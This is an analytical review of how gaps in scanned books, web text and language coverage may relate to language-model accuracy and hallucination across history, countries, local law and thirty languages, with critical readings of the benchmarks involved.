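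Most of the text appears readable. Google's own quality score and a second tool's score both average 88 out of 100. But neither score is based on comparing the text with the page, and the two differ by about ten points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries. Volumes that consist mainly of tables, graphs or sheet music are often unusable. In ordinary prose, page numbers and running heads end up in the middle of sentences. The team wrote software to repair this for the five most common languages, so a book in Polish or Hebrew is available only in its uncorrected form.

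Pictures were missing altogether until August 2026, when Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, released 22.6 million illustrations, charts, pieces of music and other items from the same volumes. Many have captions written by a language model, which the researchers label as experimental. Without that label, readers could mistake a wrong caption for something the book says.

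### Libraries and companies that scan for AI

Other libraries are also opening their scans to AI. In August 2026, HathiTrust announced a five-year project to improve the text of its 19 million digitized volumes and make them available for noncommercial uses, including specialized language models. A $5 million grant funds the project (Vautour, 2026, *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*). In Norway, a government mandate led to negotiations with rights holders over newspapers and literature, with payment among the subjects (Brygfjeld, 2025, slides). Such agreements could add twentieth-century texts, which are scarce in Harvard's collection because of copyright.

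AI companies have gone further by buying books and doing their own scanning. Court filings made public in January 2026 revealed Anthropic's plan, called Project Panama, to "destructively scan all the books in the world". As Bruggeman (2026) explains in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*, this involved cutting off the spines, scanning the pages and discarding what was left.

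Amazon does the same. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (2026), Maiberg arranged for a bookseller to hide a tracking device in an anonymous order of around 1,000 books. The order ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scan books all day. Amazon confirmed only that it buys books to improve its products and services.

It is hard to tell which gaps this fills. Booksellers told Maiberg that the choice of titles seemed random, but one bulk request to a Dutch dealer was much more specific. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), relying on a report in Fortune, says the request listed 3,001 ISBNs, mostly for academic books from 2020 and 2021. It came from 2077AI, which describes itself as a nonprofit that builds open datasets.

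A buyer who orders by ISBN will miss nearly everything printed before about 1970, when publishers began using those numbers, unless there is a modern reprint. Buying second-hand also favours books that sold well enough to leave copies in circulation. Such an order is unlikely to include the family edition of Setsuko's diary or a single-volume novel from 1838 that few libraries thought worth having.

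Outsiders also cannot learn much about coverage from the companies' scans. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, complains that no record shows which titles the companies took. Harvard publishes a catalogue entry for each volume, so anyone can compare its collection with an independent list. Nobody outside Anthropic or Amazon can do that with those companies' scans, so a researcher who assumes that a book is absent from a new model's training data may now be wrong.

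### Whether scanning bias causes model errors

The link between unscanned books and wrong answers seems plausible, but none of the research on scanning described so far tested it. The closest research is on which books a model has memorized.

In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues gave GPT-4 short passages from 571 works of fiction with a character's name removed and asked it to supply the name, which is nearly impossible without knowing the book. It did best on out-of-copyright classics, science fiction and fantasy, and badly on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. Its success rose with the number of times a book's passages appeared on the web. GPT-4 also made fewer errors when dating the books it had memorized, but this may be because more has been written about famous books, including their dates.

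GPT-4 is several generations old, and the exact results no longer describe current models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found the same unevenness in open models by measuring how much of a book each one could reproduce. The highest rate for any model was 81% for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, 2.6% for the well-known *Murder on the Orient Express*, and 1.3% for *Nixon in China*. All three books were already in digital form, so differences this large can arise without any difference in scanning.

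Scanned books can change what a model writes. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on HathiTrust books from 1880 to 1914. It imitated the prose of the period much better than a modern model did. But nobody varied which books from those years it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a library leaves some of them out.

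A test like the one in *Speak, Memory* needs passages in digital form, which unscanned novels lack. To write questions about one, someone has to visit a library and read it. Researchers could start with Riddell and Bassett's list and read the 20 missing novels and a selection of the others. They could then ask models about the plots and record how often the models invented an answer or declined to give one.

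With 20 unscanned novels, the test would detect only a large effect. If a model invented plots for 60% of the 106 scanned novels and 80% of the unscanned ones, the difference would be about twice its standard error, and anything smaller would be hard to distinguish from chance. The unscanned novels probably also had fewer reviews and fewer later readers, so a model might know less about them even if every page were online.

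A better design would be to scan the missing novels, put the text on open websites and question models trained before and after. The novels that had already been scanned would serve as a control, because a newer model may answer better about all the novels for other reasons. This would resemble the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, but with text added instead of removed.

Their results suggest that the improvement might be small, since deletion made little difference to questions that few documents covered. A newly scanned novel would usually add just one document that mentions its minor characters, and a model might learn almost nothing about them from it. Retrieval could still find a character who appears in only one book.

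## Accuracy on world history and country facts by era and region

If a model correctly answers a question about the French Revolution but not one about the Mali Empire, the cause may be a lack of text about Mali, or the second question may be harder. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by using a database that records the same facts for every society or country, and asking one question hundreds of times with only the name and date changed. Such a database also covers places that few people would think to write a quiz question about.

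However, an identically worded question can be harder to answer for some societies than for others. For example, the question of whether a society had written fiction is very easy if the society existed before writing.

### Six hundred societies and four possible answers

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this kind, built from the Seshat Global History Databank. Since 2011, Seshat's researchers have recorded the features of past societies, mostly ones that existed between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. They chose 35 areas around the world, such as Upper Egypt, the Paris Basin and the Big Island of Hawaii, and described the societies that occupied each one over time. The test uses about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies, drawn from over 2,700 scholarly sources.

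Each entry gives one of four values for a feature of a society in a given period, and the models had to choose among them. "Present" and "absent" mean that evidence points to the answer. "Inferred present" and "inferred absent" mean that direct evidence is sparse or lacking, but indirect evidence favours one side. One example asks about fiction in the Pre-Ceramic Period, from 7800 to 7200 BCE, and the answer is "absent". Another asks whether the Fatimid Caliphate had state buildings devoted to knowledge, and the answer is "present" because a Hall of Wisdom with a library opened there in 1005.

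Since "present" is the correct answer to 47% of the questions, a model could get 47% right by always giving that answer. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage correct for each of the four answers. A model that did this would get 100% for "present" and 0% for the other three, so its balanced accuracy would be 25%.

The seven models tested in August 2024 scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* reports that their ordinary accuracy was between 39% and 53%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B would have got more questions right by always answering "present".

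The models also had difficulty when they didn't have to distinguish direct from indirect evidence. In a version with only "present" and "absent" as answers, they scored 58 to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o was about 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in both versions.

These figures are out of date, because the Stanford page lists only the same seven models, which developers have since replaced several times. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026), a more recent review, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores were much lower on global subjects than on Western ones, and on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. A high score on a familiar history exam is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on Seshat's questions.

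HiST-LLM also does not measure confabulation directly. Under its instructions, the models had to answer even if they were unsure, so a wrong answer shows a lack of knowledge but not whether the model would have abstained if allowed.

### Why models did better on earlier periods

Models were generally more accurate on societies that left no writing than on recent societies. If accuracy depended on how many documents survive from a period, they would have been least accurate on the societies without writing.

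| Period | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 45.1% | 55.3% | 40.7% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 45.0% | 53.5% | 48.6% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 1,830 | 42.6% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| 1–500 CE | 3,570 | 40.4% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 7,343 | 38.5% | 43.8% | 43.0% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 35.7% | 38.7% | 39.7% |

The trend has exceptions. The average was only 36.1% on the 34 questions from before 8000 BCE, and GPT-4o did about equally well on the first and last periods in the table. But each of the seven models scored lower on questions about the years from 1500 to 2000 than it did overall.

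One possible explanation is that the number of surviving documents is a poor guide to how much training text covers a society. Language models learn about ancient societies mainly from modern writing, and there may be far more of it about Sumer than about many small societies of the eighteenth century. Seshat's entries for later periods include Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, between 1775 and 1886, so a recent date does not guarantee plenty of text. The result would contradict the finding that accuracy rises with document counts only if the training data contained more documents about the later societies in the test. Hauser and colleagues did not measure this, but suggest it as future work.

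Questions about early periods may also be easier. A model can rule out written fiction in the Pre-Ceramic Period from the date alone, and the same is true of many features of states, armies and legal systems. By 1600 CE, some societies had these features and others did not, so the model needs information about the particular society. Balanced accuracy removes the benefit of always giving the most common answer, but it does not correct for this difference in difficulty.

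The mix of correct answers could also distort the comparison. Three models scored exactly 33.3% on the questions from before 8000 BCE. A model gets that score by always choosing the same answer if only three of the four answers are ever correct, so guessing in that period probably gives 33.3% instead of 25%. If the same were true of 8000–6000 BCE, the models' average of 45.1% would be 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, instead of 27%. The figure for 1500–2000 CE is 14% if all four answers occur, so most of the difference between the two periods would disappear.

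Rare answers also make scores from small groups unstable. If "inferred present" were the correct answer to only 10 of the 349 questions from 8000–6000 BCE, each of those ten would count for 2.5 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues report the mix of answers only for the whole dataset, but they have released the data, so other researchers could check the mix for each period.

The format may have caused further errors. The general instructions listed "absent" as option B, but in the questions B was "inferred present" and "absent" was D. Only "present" had the same letter in both places, so any model that followed the instructions would have lost points on the other three answers. Most models probably followed the order in the questions, since the worked examples did. The mismatch would affect the comparison between periods if models made this mistake more often for some periods than for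 others.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that models can handle the limited knowledge we have of early societies but struggle with the complexity of later ones. They found evidence against a simpler explanation, that accuracy falls merely because Seshat has more entries for later periods. In the Basin of Mexico, the number of entries was roughly constant between 5000 and 1000 BCE, but GPT-4 Turbo was still more accurate on the earlier years. Because this trend appears within a single region, it also can't come entirely from comparing different parts of the world.

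The published data don't settle which remaining explanation is right. Easy absences seem the most likely to systematically favour early periods, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to predict each answer from the feature and date alone, using Seshat's records for other societies at that time. If models beat those predictions by the same margin in every period, they would contain no more information about early societies than about later ones.

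### Differences within a region

Scores in HiST-LLM varied less by region than by period. The seven models averaged 42.1% on Latin America, 38.9% on Europe, 36.5% on sub-Saharan Africa and 35.5% on Oceania. They averaged lower on Europe than on North Africa and western Asia, although the web contains an enormous amount of text about European history. GPT-3.5 did better on sub-Saharan Africa than on any other region except Latin America.

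The regional averages also combine places with very different scores. All the questions about sub-Saharan Africa concern two areas, the Niger Inland Delta and the Ghanaian coast. GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.4% on the Niger delta, the same as its average for Europe, but only 25.2% on the Ghanaian coast. Within Europe, it scored 48.5% on the Paris Basin and 29.5% on the Lena River Valley in Siberia.

Some of these local scores come from only a few hundred questions and have the same problem with rare answers. But they suggest that a continent is too large a unit for studying thin records. A model's training data could include a lot about the medieval cities of the Niger and almost nothing about societies a few hundred miles away.

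### National statistics

Present-day countries are easier to compare because international organisations publish the same statistics for nearly all of them. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions. Each model was asked 2,225 questions covering about 200 countries.

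The error is the difference between the model's figure and the correct one, divided by the larger of the two. If a country has 10 million people, answers of 8 million and 12.5 million both have an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich.

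The regional gap appeared in every model, including one from Cohere that looked up web pages before answering, and for each of the 11 statistics. These results are stronger evidence of a regional difference than HiST-LLM provides, but several things other than thin records could contribute to the gap.

Some of the statistics are easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer 100% without knowing anything else about the country. The error measure can also penalize small numbers. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, an answer of 0.2 has an error of 0.5. If another emits 14 tonnes, an answer of 15 has an error of only 0.07, although it is wrong by ten times as many tonnes.

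Figures also go out of date faster for some countries than for others. A five-year-old population figure is about 12% too low if the population grows by 2.5% a year, but only about 1.5% too low if it grows by 0.3%. A model's errors would differ this much even if it had learned both figures equally well from equally common documents. Moayeri and colleagues found signs that some models' answers were slightly out of date, but did not estimate how much of the regional gap this caused.

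None of these problems affects all 11 statistics in the same way, so together they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Models probably did know less about poorer countries. But WorldBench cannot show whether they were also more likely to confabulate about them, because it excluded the 11% of responses from which its software could not extract a number, including refusals to answer.

### Two recent tests that disagree about Africa

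Two 2026 studies of newer models reached opposite results on Africa. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each answer is a list of 3 to 10 items, as in the question of which American college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. The 34 models tested generally did best on North and South America and worst on Africa and Asia.

The score combines the share of a model's listed items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the model listed. If the correct list has three items and a model lists four, including two of those three, it scores 57%. Among models run without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7% with extended reasoning. These models were far newer than those in WorldBench, so regional gaps still existed in 2026.

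Missing documents cannot be the main cause of the gap in ListQA, because every answer was on Wikipedia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran think it likely that the African facts appeared in fewer other places, but they did not count documents. The sample is also very uneven, with 78% of the questions about North America.

The other study found almost no deficit for Africa. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 8,640 French multiple-choice questions from OpenQuizzDB, a website for quiz organisers. The table shows average accuracy on questions about four continents, grouped by where the models came from.

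| Developers' location | Africa | North America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America (10 models) | 61% | 61% | 59% | 53% |
| Europe (16 models) | 57% | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| Asia (4 models) | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |

The Swiss model Apertus 70B scored 77% on Africa and 67% on Europe. Aya 32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, scored 79% and 70%.

This doesn't mean the models know more about Africa than about Europe. The African questions include well-known subjects such as ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. People writing a quiz for a French audience can ask what colour the label is on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, but they are much less likely to ask that about a Ghanaian beer. None of the 30 models answered the Delirium Tremens question correctly.

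If ListQA also includes more obscure facts about the places it covers most, its North American questions would be unusually hard. Models still did better on them, so this bias would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But the mix of topics in ListQA might differ between continents, and models did much better on questions about travel than on those about lifestyle. A fair comparison would need the same mix of topics for each continent.

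Both studies found that recent facts were harder. Mosolova and Seddah report the best results on historical and timeless questions and lower ones on recent decades, particularly since 2000. In ListQA, every model did better on timeless questions than on questions limited to particular years, which mostly concern the period since 2017. HiST-LLM found a similar pattern, but the likely causes are different. Facts about the last few years have had little time to spread across the web, and many of the recent trivia questions concern celebrities, films and news. Neither explanation applies to most of HiST-LLM's most recent period, which starts in 1500.

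The period labels in the trivia study are also approximate. A language model assigned them, and human checkers judged 79.5% of a sample to be correct, compared with 92% for the continent labels.

### Local law in three cities

The tests so far cover whole countries or continents, but many practical questions depend on a smaller area. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, such as a landlord failing to return a deposit, and removed anything that revealed the location. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to name and summarize a law that applied to the problem for each of Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

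Lawyers looked up each law and compared it with the summary. They counted an answer as a minor hallucination if it was mostly accurate, for example if it described the right rule but gave the wrong subsection. Anything less accurate was a major hallucination.

| City | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

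The models invented an entire law in only 0.5% of answers. More often, they cited a section that did not exist or attributed the wrong contents to a real section, much like Gemini's references for the missing will.

The difference between cities could reflect the amount of legal text online. Curran and colleagues suggest that a larger population produces more websites and articles about its laws. California has about 39 million people, compared with about 8 million in New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. They could not test this explanation because they had no access to the models' training data.

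The Sydney results showed a suggestive difference between national and state law. The models hallucinated in 39% of answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales.

But the two laws also cover different subjects, and housing questions were harder than employment questions in all three cities. In Los Angeles, the hallucination rate was 55% for housing and 43% for employment, a difference of 12 percentage points. In Sydney, the rates were 79% and 41%, a difference of 37 points. If the subject itself makes housing questions 12 points harder everywhere, it accounts for about a third of Sydney's difference. The rest could come from there being less text about state law, though other differences between the two legal systems could also contribute.

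The cities also differ in how their laws are organised. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. In California, the Family Code alone covered many family disputes, while in London the models had to choose among several acts. A question can therefore be harder for one city because the answer could be in more places, even if each law has the same amount written about it.

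*Place Matters* measures consistency by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appears. The more often the model repeated that answer word for word, the less likely the answer was to contain a hallucination. This correlation, at −0.89, is the strongest in the paper, and it does not involve the amount of training text. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60, and not statistically significant at the 5% level. Repeating a question may therefore help identify doubtful answers, but it does not show why a model is uncertain.

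### Separating thin records from other causes

Finding regional gaps in many studies is not strong evidence that thin records cause them. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test with more than 23,000 questions about notable events, models did better on countries with higher GDP and human development. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. A shortage of text about poorer countries could explain both results, but so could harder questions or statements from those countries.

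*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models' local knowledge with over 12,000 questions based on census data, local news and social media. Accuracy also depended strongly on the type of source, and models had particular trouble with numbers in questions about statistics. A model might therefore do poorly on questions about a place in a test like WorldBench but better on questions about its local news.

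Researchers could check for differences in difficulty by giving models the page that contains the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did the same for some of the models in ListQA, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 34.6% to 84.7%, so the models could answer most of the questions when they had the facts. The published comparison reports simple and complex lists separately, but it doesn't break results down by continent. The invented figures below show why that breakdown would be useful.

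| | From memory | With the page, if the questions are equally hard | With the page, if the African questions are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American questions | 36% | 85% | 85% |
| African questions | 21% | 85% | 70% |

In the third column, the gap disappears when the model no longer has to rely on memory. In the last column, the whole gap remains, so something other than a lack of text about Africa could explain it. A real result would probably fall between the two.

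A remaining gap could also come from grading. ListQA uses a language model as the grader, and it agreed with people on 92.8% of individual items in a sample. The researchers found similar agreement across topics and question types, but the grader might still make more mistakes with names that have several English spellings. The answer key can also introduce errors, because ListQA treats a single Wikipedia table as complete and a model loses points for a correct item that the table leaves out. If tables about African subjects have more omissions, models will seem to know less about Africa than they do.

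HiST-LLM has a different grading problem because its answer key depends on how researchers interpreted the evidence. In one example, the answer is "absent", with a note that there is "no evidence" that Persian kings became gods after death. Another researcher might have chosen "inferred absent". Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, and the Seshat team expected review to change fewer than 5% of the rest. That is reassuring about the overall scores, but the share of changed entries could be higher for societies with little direct evidence.

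Even with fair questions and grading for every region, researchers would still have to measure how much text there is about each one. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024) estimated this indirectly from tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so a place name split into many pieces was probably rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. By this measure, Western countries were overrepresented. The method estimates how common a place's name is, but not how often a particular fact about the place appears.

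Counting documents that contain both the subject and the answer would be more informative, as it was for Dante and Florence. Mosolova and Seddah searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for words related to their quiz topics. They used the counts to show that some topics were fairly rare, but didn't use them to explain the differences between continents. A study could compare African and European questions whose answers appear in the same number of documents. If Olmo did equally well on both, the amount of text would be a good explanation for the gap in its scores. If it still did worse on the African questions, the cause would have to be something else, such as ambiguous names or harder questions.

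## Hallucination rates compared across thirty languages

Most of the tests of history, statistics and law asked their questions in English or French. The amount of text in other languages has little to do with how many people speak them, so a model may also do worse just because of the language of the question.

### Pages and speakers

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, lists the number of speakers of 30 languages and each language's share of the pages in a March 2026 Common Crawl archive. The last column of the table shows how many pages some of those shares would make up in a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, the size of October's archive.

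| Language | Speakers | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 million | 1.15% | 2,480 |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 0.038% | 2,220 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 41.06% | 590 |
| Chinese | 1.1 billion | 4.99% | 98 |
| Arabic | 370 million | 0.65% | 38 |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 12 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% | 5 |
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% | 3 |

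Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, but it is still a low-resource language (one with little digital text) because it has only about 820,000 pages in total. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low figure to the Philippine web being mostly in English. The Philippines may therefore be well covered online despite the shortage of pages in Tagalog.

Ready-made datasets are even less balanced than the web. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Spanish accounts for 4.4% of Common Crawl's pages but only 0.2% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. English-only datasets make up 57.4% of that volume, and multilingual datasets, which may include some Spanish, make up another 35%.

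These shares depend on how people count. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2 to assign each page one main language. Burkert and colleagues think it undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares Common Crawl with W3Techs, which surveys whole websites. In July 2026, English accounted for 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages and 49.6% of W3Techs' websites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), which uses a program designed to account for multilingual websites, gives English only 22% of the pages on the million most visited sites.

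Part of the imbalance comes from the crawl, since Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. But errors of this size could not explain an 800-fold difference between two languages that use the Latin alphabet.

A language with a small share of the web can still have a lot of text. Persian has only 0.70% of Common Crawl's pages, yet Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. They argue that Persian has plenty of ordinary text but lacks labelled examples for some tasks and specialist subjects. The term "low-resource" can refer to a shortage of either ordinary text or labelled examples.

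### Languages that people speak but rarely write online

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 living languages offline and online. Its vitality score combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard scale of endangerment, which runs from 0 for an international language to 10 for an extinct one. The scale reflects whether parents pass the language on to their children and whether institutions support it.

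Their digitality score combines a language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the datasets and models on Hugging Face, and a catalogue of language archives. They computed each score with a statistical method that reduces several measures to a single scale, then sorted the languages into four groups.

| Group | Vitality | Digital presence | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
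| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

Khanna and Li's main example of the imbalance is Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence. They find that the Invisible Giants are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, and argue that colonial language policies are a major cause. The map fits that argument, but the scores don't measure colonial policy, so they can't be used to separate its effects from those of poverty or late internet access.

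The 27%, like the size of every group, depends heavily on where Khanna and Li drew the lines between high and low. They define "high" as above the median, and no more than half of all languages can be above a median. Yet Strongholds and Invisible Giants, the two groups with high vitality, add up to 60%. The charts appear to divide the languages at zero on a standardized scale, which is the average. Had they used medians, half the languages would have high vitality and half would have high digital presence, so there would have to be as many Digital Echoes as Invisible Giants.

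The paper also describes the Invisible Giants as about 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers". This can't be true of most of them, because only a few hundred languages have even one million. The standard versions of the two language-identification programs that Khanna and Li used recognize fewer than 200 languages, so they would assign a page in almost any other language to the wrong one. Some languages may therefore be less invisible than their scores suggest, though a developer who filters text with the same programs would lose those pages too.

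None of this undermines individual comparisons, such as the one between Javanese and Icelandic. The typology also does not measure what speakers know but have never written down in any language.

### How the thirty-language study worked

If models hallucinate more in languages with less text, they should hallucinate more in Sindhi than in German. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this in 30 languages.

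The researchers drew articles at random from each language's own Wikipedia, keeping only those with at least 2,000 characters and signs of editing by several people. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions, two for nearly every article. In a check of five languages, the article contained the answer 98% of the time. Eleven open models from six families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters each, then wrote long answers without seeing the articles.

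Checking so many answers by hand would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a detector. They took about 30,000 English passages in which a language model had inserted labelled errors and machine-translated them into all 30 languages. They then trained a version of Llama 3 on these passages to read a Wikipedia article and an answer, and label each token of the answer as hallucinated or not.

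The detector makes mistakes, and the final estimate corrects for them:

hallucination rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

Here *H* is the number of tokens the detector flagged and *N* is the number of tokens in all the answers. *P*, the precision, is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated. *R*, the recall, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. About 800 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. They make up 60% of all hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 1,333 and the hallucination rate is 13.3%.

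To estimate *P* and *R*, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write test passages in every language and plant errors in them. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also paid people to label the errors. The detector matched GPT-4's labels much more closely than the human labels. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 out of 100 against GPT-4's labels and 65.0 against the human labels.

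### No link between web text and the rate of error

Contrary to expectation, the estimated hallucination rates across the 30 languages did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest average rate, at 5.8% of tokens. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%.

Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. The hallucination rate had almost no correlation with length (−0.05).

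Differences between models were easier to explain. Averaged over all languages, the models' rates ranged from 7% to 12%, and the smaller models generally hallucinated more. Models that officially support more languages had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.88, but the reported *p*-value of 0.049 implies that it rests on only about five data points. The Gemma models had the lowest rates across 30 languages although their developer lists only English, so the number of officially supported languages is a poor guide to what a model can do.

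The lack of a correlation across languages is surprising, but it is weaker evidence than 51,133 questions might suggest, because the correction for 25 of the 30 languages depends entirely on GPT-4's labels. Where people had also labelled the passages, their labels lowered one German estimate from 11.5% to 8.7% and raised one Turkish estimate from 11.8% to 13.2%, which made the Turkish rate about 50% higher than the German one. Changes of that size could hide a moderate trend or move a language far up or down the ranking.

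Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend GPT-4's labels by showing that estimates based on them have a correlation of 0.83 with estimates based on human labels. Part of that agreement is automatic, because *P* and *R* are the same for every model within a language. Changing the labels therefore multiplies all the models' rates in that language by the same factor and leaves their relative differences intact. Comparisons between languages could still go wrong, and the correlation tests them on only five languages.

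The estimates also varied widely between runs. One Arabic estimate of 9.2% had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. Random variation like this makes any real correlation look weaker.

### Higher rates in Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached a different result with their MultiWikiQHalluA test. They gave five models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. They counted as a hallucination anything in a model's answer that the article does not support. They created detector training data in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European languages, but reported model results for only four. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated token.

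| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic. Larger models hallucinated much less in Icelandic than smaller ones did, but even the best model hallucinated in about one of every six answers.

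Some of the difference could come from the detector. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with noisier training data, and that words in such languages often break into more tokens. Both problems would raise the share of answers with at least one flag. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, it will flag 18% of correct 20-token answers, and 26% if the same answers take 30 tokens in Icelandic.

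The detector's published accuracy figures cover only Danish and German. They are almost identical, at about 90% of tokens, so detector quality probably does not explain why hallucination rates were higher in Danish than in German. Such a comparison matters most for Icelandic, but none exists.

### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different abilities. Thoresen and Smart gave their models text containing the answer, so the models had to read the language and write a faithful answer in it. The models in the thirty-language study had to supply facts from memory. A model can be poor at reading Icelandic without being especially bad at recalling facts when prompted in Icelandic.

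Other evidence confirms that models are more skilled in languages with more text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. This skill probably also affects how well models read a Wikipedia article in that language.

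Question difficulty also differed. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wrote separate questions for each language, based on that language's Wikipedia. The Sindhi questions would be easy for a model that learned the subjects in English if the longer Sindhi articles are mostly about well-known countries and people, and the Hebrew questions would be harder if the Hebrew articles go into more detail about obscure subjects. Thoresen and Smart also used articles from each language's Wikipedia, but the model could read them, so a subject's obscurity mattered much less.

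Long answers give a model more ways to avoid errors. Asked in Sindhi about a battle, a model might write several sentences about its importance and how many people still remember it, which could contain no false tokens and no useful information. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues deliberately measured only whether statements were correct, not whether the answer included the facts the user wanted. An answer of "I don't know" would also lower the rate. Vague statements help a model avoid errors much less when the task is to find a particular name or date in an article.

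Detector errors could bias the two studies' results in opposite directions. The thirty-language study's detector was trained on machine translations, and its recall in Sindhi has been measured only on errors that GPT-4 planted. If the models' own errors in Sindhi are harder to spot, the detector misses more than the formula allows for, and the true rate is above 5.8%. In Icelandic, false alarms would make Thoresen and Smart's rates too high.

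The two studies also tested models of different sizes. The thirty-language study included no model above 9 billion parameters, while Thoresen and Smart tested one tiny model and four with 12 to 70 billion. None of these models is close to the current frontier. Burkert and colleagues found that the translation gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages is narrowing with successive releases, so the gap in Icelandic is probably smaller in the best models of late 2026 than in the ones tested.

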